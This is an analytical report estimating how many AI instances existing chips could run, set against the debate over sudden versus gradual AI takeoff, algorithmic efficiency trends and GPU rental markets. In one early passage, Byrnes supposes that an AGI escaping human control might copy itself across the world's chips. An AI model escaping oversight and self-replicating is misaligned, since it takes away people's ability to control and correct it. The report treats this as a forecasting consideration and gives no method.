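Stewart Hunter and Taylor's choice to count only the training machines matters more than the mistakes. They argued that a company that built AGI would have to compete with other companies for more chips, and that a government that built it would probably refuse to run it on hardware outside its control.

Byrnes objected in a comment that, for most purposes, the relevant number is how many AGIs could run on most of the world's chips, because AGIs would soon be running on them. The code might leak or be stolen, and people everywhere would then run it. An AGI that escaped human control might copy itself widely. Other developers might reproduce the work within months. A company that could turn rented chips directly into the work of skilled staff could outbid every other customer of the cloud providers and spend its earnings on renting more. If two companies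 had AGI, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run AGI whichever won. He made an exception for a developer that used its first months to do something decisive.

The study's reply was that the contained period might last a while, since a barely general AI would be less able to escape and long contracts tie up much of the world's hardware. Another commenter added that the company's income would depend on how quickly customers decided to buy. These arguments are about timing and don't make the training machines the right measure of what the existing chips could run.

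The method also undercounts what a single developer has. For 2025 it gives 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 28,000 H100s at full speed. If training achieved 40% of peak, the real cluster would have about 70,000. OpenAI had 25 times as many at the end of that year. The gap arises because the largest training run uses a small share of a developer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs.

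Byrnes would divide all the world's computing capacity, including home PCs, by 10^14 FLOP/s. For the end of 2025, that gives 160 million instances in data centres and perhaps 20 million on gaming cards.

### Token counts for chips that exist

Epoch AI has made the most careful token count for a real developer. It estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, and that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Allowing for low utilisation, this implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages gave 20 trillion, and the median of the combined estimate was 19 trillion.

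Epoch AI first assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. Epoch AI also tried a measure that relies less on treating all tokens as equal. METR, a research organisation, times people on software tasks and tests whether AI systems can complete them. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task that took a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Weighing the two approaches, Epoch AI settled on 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

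At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, Epoch AI calculates that the same chips could run about 100,000 human-brain equivalents. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its earlier estimate of 7 million, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 70.

The gap is still large because the amounts of computation per worker differ. At GPT-5's computation per token, a person who thinks 8.4 tokens a second corresponds to about 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. On the METR measure, the figure is between 3 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^14. A token count therefore implies a low estimate of the brain's computation, mostly at or below Byrnes's. That could be evidence that he is right, but it could also mean little, because the count leaves out everything the models cannot do. A pocket calculator matches a person at long division with a few thousand transistors, but this doesn't show that a few thousand transistors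 could do everything a person does.

If all 16 million H100-equivalents ran GPT-5 the way OpenAI's chips did, Epoch AI's figure would scale to about 230 million digital workers, compared with 16 million brain-equivalents. caseymilkweed estimated that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, the 16 million chips could do the work of 32 million experts at any moment, or about 134 million full-time jobs. The two results are within a factor of two of each other, and both count only tasks that models can already do.

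01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI found for OpenAI alone. One of its three methods divides the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year by the price of a worker's tokens, so it measures what customers buy rather than what the chips could do. The post also assigns each worker 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day, which is 12 times Epoch AI's thinking-speed figure.

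The number of tokens in a day's work is the weak point of all these estimates, much as computation per brain is in the other method. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as poorly measured. One commenter on the forum put eight hours of analyst-type work at 7 to 30 million tokens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, mostly cheap text that the model had already processed once. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by mithils3, reports that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by its 2026 developer conference. That is the output of 440 million people if a day's work takes 240,000 tokens, but 3.6 million people if it takes 30 million.

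### Agents in use

Estimates of how many brain-equivalents the chips could run are far higher than the number of AI agents anyone has reported running. Agents carry out a task over many steps, which makes them the closest existing thing to digital workers. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 running at a time on one internal platform in 2026, or one for every 40 H100-equivalents the company was using at the end of 2025. That number excludes everything Anthropic's customers run, which probably takes up far more of its chips. Dean expects a leading developer to run ten times as many, or 300,000 copies, for research in early 2027.

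OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of work a day on its coding agent Codex, spread over several agents at once. That is equivalent to two or three agents running around the clock for each person. If all 10,000 or so employees of the leading developers worked this way, they would keep about 25,000 agents running, and at 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips for that would fit in one moderately large data centre. For now, the number of agents that people run on their own work probably depends more on how much they can think of to delegate and have time to check than on the hardware.

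## Whether an algorithm as efficient as the brain would arrive suddenly

Existing chips could suddenly run many more AI workers only if the computation each one needs fell quickly. Suppose the first AI that can do a person's job needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. The 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 could then run 16,000 instances. If programmers cut the requirement to 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips could run 16 million.

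If software efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a thousand-fold gain takes 3.9 years. At 60-fold a year, it takes 1.7 years. If one discovery provides the whole gain, it could take weeks.

If the computing power needed per instance fell slowly, chip makers would keep selling chips in the meantime, so the world could end up with more instances than after a sudden fall. If software became 6 times as efficient each year and the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the number of instances would grow 15-fold a year, from 16,000 to 240,000 after one year, 3.6 million after two and 54 million after three. That is still very fast, but people would have a few years of warning.

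### Byrnes's case for a sudden discovery

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never carry out a long, open-ended project without human help, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year. People can do this, so he argues that some algorithm can too. He expects researchers to find one eventually, and he thinks it will need far less computation and engineering than language models do.

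Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million copies of roughly the same small circuit, each with about six layers of neurons, and he believes it starts out almost blank and learns from experience. The instructions for building the brain have to fit into a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design have invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that can do whatever a person can.

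The cortex proves that a learning algorithm with a person's abilities can run on about 20 watts, but not that the algorithm would be short when written for a GPU, or that people would find all its parts at about the same time.

Byrnes expects 0 to 30 person-years of work between the new approach first doing something impressive and it producing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run reaching both points in the same week.

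Many years of obscure work could come before that. Byrnes compares the new approach to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that calculate with uncertain information. Probabilistic programming has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, but most people in AI ignore it. Because language models can do a lot, the new approach would also struggle for attention and money until it did something they can't.

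Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to go quickly from useful intellectual work to superintelligence because it would learn differently from language models. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing. That makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also keeps them near the level of what people already know. A brain-like algorithm would have to work things out for itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Byrnes argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, and getting it far past that level takes little more. He can't think of an obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't already have stopped a brain-like AI from doing useful intellectual work.

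Self-improving AI plays almost no part in Byrnes's account. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is fast because the effort that goes into improving AI grows enormously. Byrnes thinks takeoff would be fast because AI would be easy to improve (Bostrom calls this low recalcitrance), so a small team of people could do the work. Byrnes expects automated AI researchers only to shorten an already short takeoff.

### Why weaker versions might come first

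According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument from the economist Robin Hanson with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one that is nearly as powerful, and that because people will use it, the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the better one arrives. He forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

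Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded to the essay in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that one can always find an earlier version of a technology, but he denied that it would have much effect. He pointed out that the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it was critical, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the *Flyer*, but not slower planes that could fly. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but less than 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select animals for usefulness, whereas engineers will be trying to make useful AI, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the chimpanzee example still shows that a small design change can open up a very wide range of abilities.

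Yudkowsky is right that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. But a nuclear pile has a critical point for a known physical reason, and nobody has identified a similar reason to expect one for intelligence. His best evidence, the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, is a single case.

Christiano's argument can also be put in terms of hardware. The first working version of an algorithm is usually inefficient, and whoever owns the largest clusters can run it long before anyone else. If the first human-level AI needed 10^21 FLOP/s, one instance would take up more than half the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the same chips could run 1,740 instances. The cost per instance would fall, and the developer could earn money from each improvement, long before an instance fitted on a single GPU. The developer would use each efficiency gain as it came,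 so no large overhang would build up.

An overhang stays hidden only if inefficient versions of the algorithm don't work or nobody tries them. They might go untried because, as Byrnes has pointed out, most tinkering happens on small clusters, and a researcher with ten GPUs doesn't get to test a new idea on a million.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that the arrival would be gradual. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He thinks early systems might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, while already beating people at some specific tasks.

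Greenblatt's thousand-fold figure refers to training. If running such a system were also a thousand times less efficient than the brain, each instance would need 10^18 FLOP/s, as in the example, and the world's chips could run 16,000 instances. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 67,000 full-time employees, nearly seven times the combined staff of the leading AI developers. An algorithm could therefore change AI research well before it was as efficient as the brain.

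### What could hold it back

Byrnes concedes that developers could copy, speed up or enlarge an AI before it reached human level, to make up for its other weaknesses. But he argues that if progress is gradual, not every ingredient can be easy to add, and some obstacle must allow the new approach to do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't see what that obstacle would be, and he challenges people who expect gradual progress to name it.

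Greenblatt thinks it will take a while to get from an algorithm that needs a thousand times the brain's computation to one that matches the brain, and that developers may run short of chips in the meantime. Byrnes expects researchers to work on efficiency early, while the approach still seems unimportant, because they would rather spend a few months programming to shorten a year-long training run than wait for it to finish. He adds that once people understand in outline how the brain learns, they will have 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult about the details. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely.

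They may disagree less about how much work is needed than about when it happens. If a few people in a neglected field spend ten years making an algorithm efficient, their slow progress will seem sudden to everyone else. If the algorithm attracts attention while it is still inefficient, large companies will do the same work in public view.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued that the brain probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps 20, since evolution keeps a change only if it helps. So researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI as capable as an unskilled worker, or one that was very expensive to run. Byrnes replied that a partial set would do nothing that language models can't do, so nobody would be impressed until the set was nearly complete. Someone else compared this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder ones that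 worked, but a person copying it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good reply to the argument from evolution, but it applies mainly to people who copy the brain. Engineers who design their own algorithm will usually prefer one that does something at every stage, if only so they can test it.

Greenblatt also thinks developers would combine the new algorithm with imitation of human writing, using perhaps 10^26 FLOP, because that would make early versions useful sooner. Byrnes doubts imitation would help. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and he thinks a habit of repeating it instead would hinder understanding. He loosely compared language models and their successor to the older Go programs and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison fits his own view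 better, since it implies that language models will do a large share of human work first, and that the new approach will then overtake people over a year or two using vast amounts of computing power.

In 25 hours of a single training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human Go player to somewhat better than the best, which resembles Byrnes's picture. But Go and chess programs had already spent many years within the human range. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's training computation was worth two to four standard deviations of human skill. By that estimate, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

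He expects general AI to gain less, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held throughout, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much. Byrnes expects researchers to train the new AI on something like ten H100s. Using 300 times as many would take 3,000 H100s, which many companies could rent, while using 40,000 times as many would take 400,000, nearly a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

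### Chess, and how often technologies jump

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that Stockfish, the strongest chess program of 2020, could play at that level on a desktop PC with a 486 processor from 1994. His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish a rating of 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 on the computing power of a 1997 PC. Kasparov's rating never passed 2,851.

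So by 1994 an ordinary PC could have played at the champion's level with the right program. Hippke puts this overhang at about ten years, or a 100- to 1,000-fold gain in computing power, close to the thousand-fold gain in the example. It never caused a jump, because programmers closed the gap gradually. Spread over the 23 years from 1997 to 2020, a gain of that size averages 1.2- to 1.35-fold a year. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, so the newest methods would have helped less in 1994. He thinks future algorithms will probably get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware, but the chess record is weak evidence of how quickly that will happen.

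Cannell thinks overhangs of this size don't last. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he notes that video game programmers usually haven't needed decades to reach the limits of each new machine. No engineer will get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600. He also argues that evolution has tested brain circuits for hundreds of millions of years, arriving at similar designs in distantly related animals, and that AI researchers have rediscovered the same designs. A radically better design is therefore unlikely to remain undiscovered, and it would run badly on chips that manufacturers increasingly build for today's algorithms.

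The two cases are compatible because programmers have good reason to optimize fully for a console, which has millions of buyers and stays the same for years, whereas nobody was still improving chess programs for the 486 in 2020. Today's accelerators are more like the console, since companies spend billions of dollars making their programs run well on them. That makes a large overhang within the current approach unlikely, but this reasoning applies less to an approach that nobody has tried.

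Byrnes's argument depends on today's AI being much less efficient than the brain, not on designs better than the brain, which are the main subject of Cannell's argument about evolution. But Cannell also disputes that today's AI is much less efficient. He estimates that training a human-level AI on GPUs would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the compute used to train GPT-4.

AI Impacts searched for past technologies that had jumped ahead of their trend. It found ten events that each produced more than a century's worth of progress, at the earlier rate, on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. One of the ten was nuclear weapons, which greatly increased explosive energy per kilogram. Because the search focused on likely jumps, a technology picked at random would jump less often than the sample suggests.

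Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where a breakthrough would be very profitable. His counterexamples are the torpedo-shaped baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Few people were looking for the first two, so they are weak evidence about a field with billions of dollars of research behind it. The chain reaction is a better comparison, because engineers couldn't build one until physicists had the theory, and AI may lack a theory too. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. Nobody knows whether a proof would be long, and many proofs that took great effort to find turned out to be elegant.

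But a simple idea can take years to make work well. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which took many years of research to reach their present level.

The base rate is also weaker evidence against Byrnes than it seems. If efficiency already improves 3-fold a year, a sudden thousand-fold gain equals about six years of progress, far short of a century. In a field moving this fast, a jump could therefore change the world without being large by historical standards.

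### How fast AI software is improving

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction, through better algorithms or data, in the training computation needed to reach the same capability. Estimates of its speed differ widely. Byrnes quotes three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). Epoch AI found that the training computation for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the computation for running a model of a given quality falls about 3-fold a year. Byrnes credits improvements in the learning algorithm with only about 30% a year since 2018, apart from the one large step at the start.

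*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), is at the other extreme. It measures how much less training computation later models need to reach an earlier model's level. The median of the individual trends was 16-fold a year, and the forecast for the coming year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Gain per year | Source | What becomes cheaper | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
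|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes | Training, from better learning algorithms only | 26 years |
| 2.8-fold | Epoch AI | Training | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model | 6.3 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei | Training | 5 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median trend | Training, when catching up | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, headline figure | Training, when catching up | 1.7 years |

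Catching up is the right comparison for an overhang because the size of the overhang depends on how fast costs fall after the first human-level AI exists. But the number of instances depends on the cost of running them. If that cost rises with the square root of training computation, as in the rule of thumb Aschenbrenner used, a 60-fold saving in training each year makes a model only about 8 times cheaper to run. A thousand-fold fall in running costs would then take 3.4 years instead of 1.7. It would take 4.6 years with MIRI's forecast of a 20-fold saving, and 6.3 years with the direct estimate of running costs. At today's rate of progress, the number of instances would therefore rise over roughly three to six years, and a rise within weeks would require a break from the trend.

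Byrnes reached his low figure by estimating the gains from separate improvements. He treats the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, as the one large step, and finds total gains of less than 10-fold since then. He attributes up to 3-fold to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and less than 1.5-fold to five smaller changes. He guesses that newer methods added another 2-fold. He attributes most other progress to better data, fitting programs to each new chip, and techniques for handling longer texts.

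Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He roughly attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to fitting the program to the hardware. The factors other than cheaper hardware multiply to 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A critic of the post's first version objected that Byrnes was relying on a study of six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and that a single newer training method, Muon, roughly doubles efficiency. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, accepted some of the criticism and raised his total from between 3- and 5-fold to 10-fold.

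Byrnes is interested in the number because of the dispute about takeoff. If developers get close to the best use of their chips soon after they find a new approach, that approach should mature quickly. It should mature slowly if they keep finding large improvements over thousands of person-years of work. Byrnes thinks the history of language models mildly supports quick maturing, though he doesn't consider the analogy strong. He thinks a brain-like AI would mature faster still, because it would depend less on data and researchers could test changes with little compute.

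Christiano partly agrees with Byrnes about this. In 2018 he found it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the best machine learning of the time within three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper estimate for the last stretch. But if researchers are that quick, they should already have found most of what today's chips can do. Byrnes's argument therefore requires that researchers take much longer to find the right approach than to refine it.

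Language models don't perfectly fit the idea of a sudden arrival either. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, observes that a modern open model still consists of the same three kinds of component as the 2017 Transformer, but that almost all the details have changed. He attributes the progress to large and small improvements in a hundred different directions, none of them easy to notice at the time.

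One finding suggests how a jump could happen within mainstream AI. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study of six innovations, found that some help more when developers train with more computation. These account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Transformer's lead over the older LSTM design widened as training runs grew, which took years because companies had to build the clusters. Large clusters would already exist for a new algorithm of this kind, so researchers could go from a small lead in a laboratory test to a very large one in one or two training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past. The finding supports Byrnes less strongly, because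 an advantage that appears only at great scale is of little use to someone with one gaming card.

### Whether language models make a new algorithm unnecessary

Byrnes's scenario depends on language models falling short. In 2025 he wrote that the world would probably find out quite soon whether they do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. Developers train these models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as well as by imitation. Byrnes had said this kind of training would not be enough.

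The acceleration counts against Byrnes, but how much depends on the task. Learning by trial and error isn't obviously limited to what humans already know, so language models can keep improving wherever a computer can check their answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. Byrnes's prediction was about projects like founding a company, where such checks are very slow or don't exist. In July 2026 he was still defending his account of a sudden takeoff, and added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* that points readers to his work on algorithmic progress.

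If language models, or systems developed from them, reach human level, the rates in the table are the best guide to what follows. Davidson has modelled such a takeoff and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That would be gradual in this report's sense, though few people would call it slow.

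If language models stall, Byrnes's scenario remains possible. The better they are by then, the more capable a new algorithm would have to be to attract attention, so it would be closer to superintelligence when people first noticed it. But it would also change less, because AI would already be doing much of the world's work and using many of its chips. Language models might even find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as search engines and programming tools do, which gets harder to believe as they improve.

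If current progress stalls, a better approach might also take a long time to arrive. One reader of Byrnes's post saw no good reason to expect one within five or ten years, given how long neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's method. A second reader replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. This reader estimated that the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. The second reader also gave human-level AI a 20% chance within ten years if current progress stalled.

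Byrnes thinks such an algorithm will probably be discovered in 5 to 25 years. If the number of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year for only the first five years, there would be about 100 times as many by the time it was discovered. An algorithm that could run 16 million brain-equivalents on the chips of 2025 could then run more than a billion.

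## How quickly a new algorithm could take over the existing chips

A brain-like algorithm would take time to spread across the world's AI chips. Its inventors would have to train a first instance, make the program run well on chips designed for other software, copy it, and get access to the chips, most of which other people own and are already using.

### Training the first instance

One way to estimate the computation needed for training is to assume that the algorithm must learn for as long as a person does. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the training would take about 10^24 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, called this the "lifetime anchor" in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. At peak speed, a thousand H100s would finish in just under 12 days, and the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would finish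 in about a minute. Cotra estimated that such a run would have cost roughly $10 million in 2019. At the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), it would cost about $750,000 at peak speed, or just under $2 million at 40% of peak.

The one-minute figure is impossible in practice. A single instance would have to think 16 million times as fast as a person, so a thought that takes a person 0.3 seconds would have to finish in 19 billionths of a second. Light travels less than six metres in that time, so a signal could not cross the data centre. The chips could instead run 16 million copies at human speed, but each copy would get only a minute of an infant's experience, and combining those minutes would not produce an adult mind.

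Training in eleven days on 1,000 chips is less extreme, but it still means learning at 1,000 times human speed. By AI Impacts' measure of how fast signals move around the brain, the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite run a brain in real time, which suggests that training would take decades. In a 2021 post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argued that this is too pessimistic. The measure assumes that signals travel between random points in the machine, but most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each handled a cube of tissue 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would stay inside one chip, and he estimates that traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the measure implies.

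His benchmark was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, which used 10^23 FLOP over 14 days of training. Ten times as much computation at the same pace would take 140 days.

The order in which things have to be learned may be harder to get around than the wiring. Suppose ten copies of a childlike AI each spend an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks or watching a baking programme. If programmers could merge everything the copies learned into one model, that model would gain ten hours of experience in one hour. Developers already do something similar with today's AI, splitting the training data among thousands of chips and combining the results. Nobody knows whether this would work for a brain-like algorithm. People can't merge what they learn separately, but that is weak evidence against it, because evolution never had a way to split and merge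 animals. Some subjects also build on others, so a copy that hasn't learned multiplication would get nothing from an hour on exponents. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that merging would work to some extent, but doesn't claim to know how much time it would save.

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives a rough guess that training from scratch to adult level would take a couple of weeks on about ten H100s. It also forecasts that the AI will learn more than 100 times as fast as a person, partly because chips are fast, copies could learn in parallel, and people spend much of their youth on things an AI developer wouldn't need.

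A hundredfold speed-up only shortens 30 years to 110 days, and shortening them to two weeks takes a speed-up of nearly 800-fold. The amount of computation is also much smaller than Cotra's. Byrnes expects training to need a thousandth of what language models used in 2022, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP based on GPT-4's figure. Ten H100s could do that in 23 days at peak speed, so his numbers are roughly consistent, but only if a brain does about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If it does 10^14, the same ten chips would need nearly four months, and if it does 10^15, more than three years. He also suggests that a single consumer GPU might manage the training in "many months", but an RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to do 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

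Cotra's estimate, by contrast, may be too high. She multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and because current AI needs far more data than a child. Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to FLOP already accounts for the difference in efficiency, and that an algorithm that learns as the brain does would need about as little data as the brain. With Cotra's factor, training takes 10^27 FLOP. At peak speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could still do that in about a week, but 1,000 H100s would need 30 years. Her factor therefore matters most for who could train the first instance, since a start-up could do it on Byrnes's figures but only a handful of companies could on hers.

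Training could take much longer if the AI had to learn by handling real objects and talking to people, because more computing power wouldn't speed up those interactions. Byrnes thinks this kind of learning is very unlikely to be necessary. He expects videos, books and virtual environments to be enough, with a little real-world practice at the end. He also expects developers to need only one or two full-length runs, because they can settle most questions in small experiments first. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once.

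### How many copies the training machines could run

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer (training) takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work (running).

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky claims that the machines used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. In his figures, adapted from Cotra's report, training takes 10^30 FLOP and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The training computation would therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. This makes the ratio of training computation to the computation one copy uses in a year about 300 million to 1.

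Real language models fall between the two. By Davidson's figures, the machines that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it for 115 days, or about 95,000 years of running in total. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his estimate that the powerful models he expects by about 2027 could run as millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training such a model took three months, the ratio would be at least 2.5 million to 1.

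Byrnes doesn't have a confident explanation for the gap. Shulman has suggested that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but our ancestors died of other causes long before that. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap, because he thinks the brain's memory is too small and people's skills tend to level off well within a lifetime.

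The ratio determines how much the developer needs other people's chips. A company that trains a language model at Karnofsky's ratio can then run an enormous workforce on machines it already controls. At Byrnes's ratio, machines that get through 30 years of brain computation in two weeks can afterwards run only about 780 instances at human speed. To run millions, the developer would need nearly everyone else's chips. Training would also take so little computation that Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations could train their own version once the method was known.

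### Making the program run well

A brain-like algorithm might not suit chips built for dense arithmetic. Cannell estimated in a comment to Byrnes that a straightforward model of the brain's 10^14 synapses would need 100 RTX 4090s, because each card can fetch only a hundredth of the data the model needs each second. Byrnes thinks one card would be enough for a well-designed program. If both are right, programmers would have to improve on the straightforward model a hundredfold before the chips could run as many instances as Byrnes expects.

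The history of deep learning gives some idea of how long a new algorithm can take to scale up. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program that ran on two gaming GPUs, showed that neural networks worked much better than rival methods. Google released TensorFlow, a toolkit for building neural networks, in 2015. PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers now use, and Google's first TPU followed in 2016. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has more than a billion parameters, in 2019. In a 2021 post, Byrnes counted seven years from AlexNet to GPT-2 and guessed that a brain-like algorithm would need three to six, since the chips, the money and the specialists in parallel programming would already be there.

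The wait for bigger data centres caused much of the delay in deep learning, so even three years may be too long an estimate. But programmers can take years to notice savings that look obvious afterwards. The Transformer dates from 2017, but FlashAttention, which computes the same result with fewer memory reads and writes, only came out in 2022.

Byrnes has since argued that most of this work would happen early, before people outside the field were paying attention. That is plausible for the chips the researchers are using, but they would have much less reason to adapt the program to TPUs or Amazon's chips. Still, a version for Nvidia's chips alone could run on most of the world's capacity. Anthropic uses all three kinds, which shows that one developer can support them, though its models rely on the dense arithmetic that all of them do well. The first instances could also do some of the programming,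 if they were good at it.

Copying an instance to other chips is the easy part. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, sending one with 100 gigabytes of knowledge takes 80 seconds, and sending one with 100 terabytes takes 22 hours.

### Getting hold of the chips

The chips are already in use. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand chips, which customers rent without a long commitment, had sold out, and the customers who had them were keeping them despite the higher prices.

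Rental prices have changed a lot since then. In early September the H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Prices of newer chips have risen more than the H100's. Since January, the H100 has gone up 35%, the B200 120% and the H200 160%, according to Ornn data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

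Long contracts tie up much of the supply. GMT8 Press reported in April that many customers were renewing H100 contracts from two or three years earlier at the original price, some of them until 2028. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* explains that most lending for new chips follows a template with a five-year guarantee, which leaves few short rentals for anyone except the cloud giants and the big AI laboratories. Buyers and sellers also negotiate each deal privately, so a newcomer can't order a million chips at a posted price.

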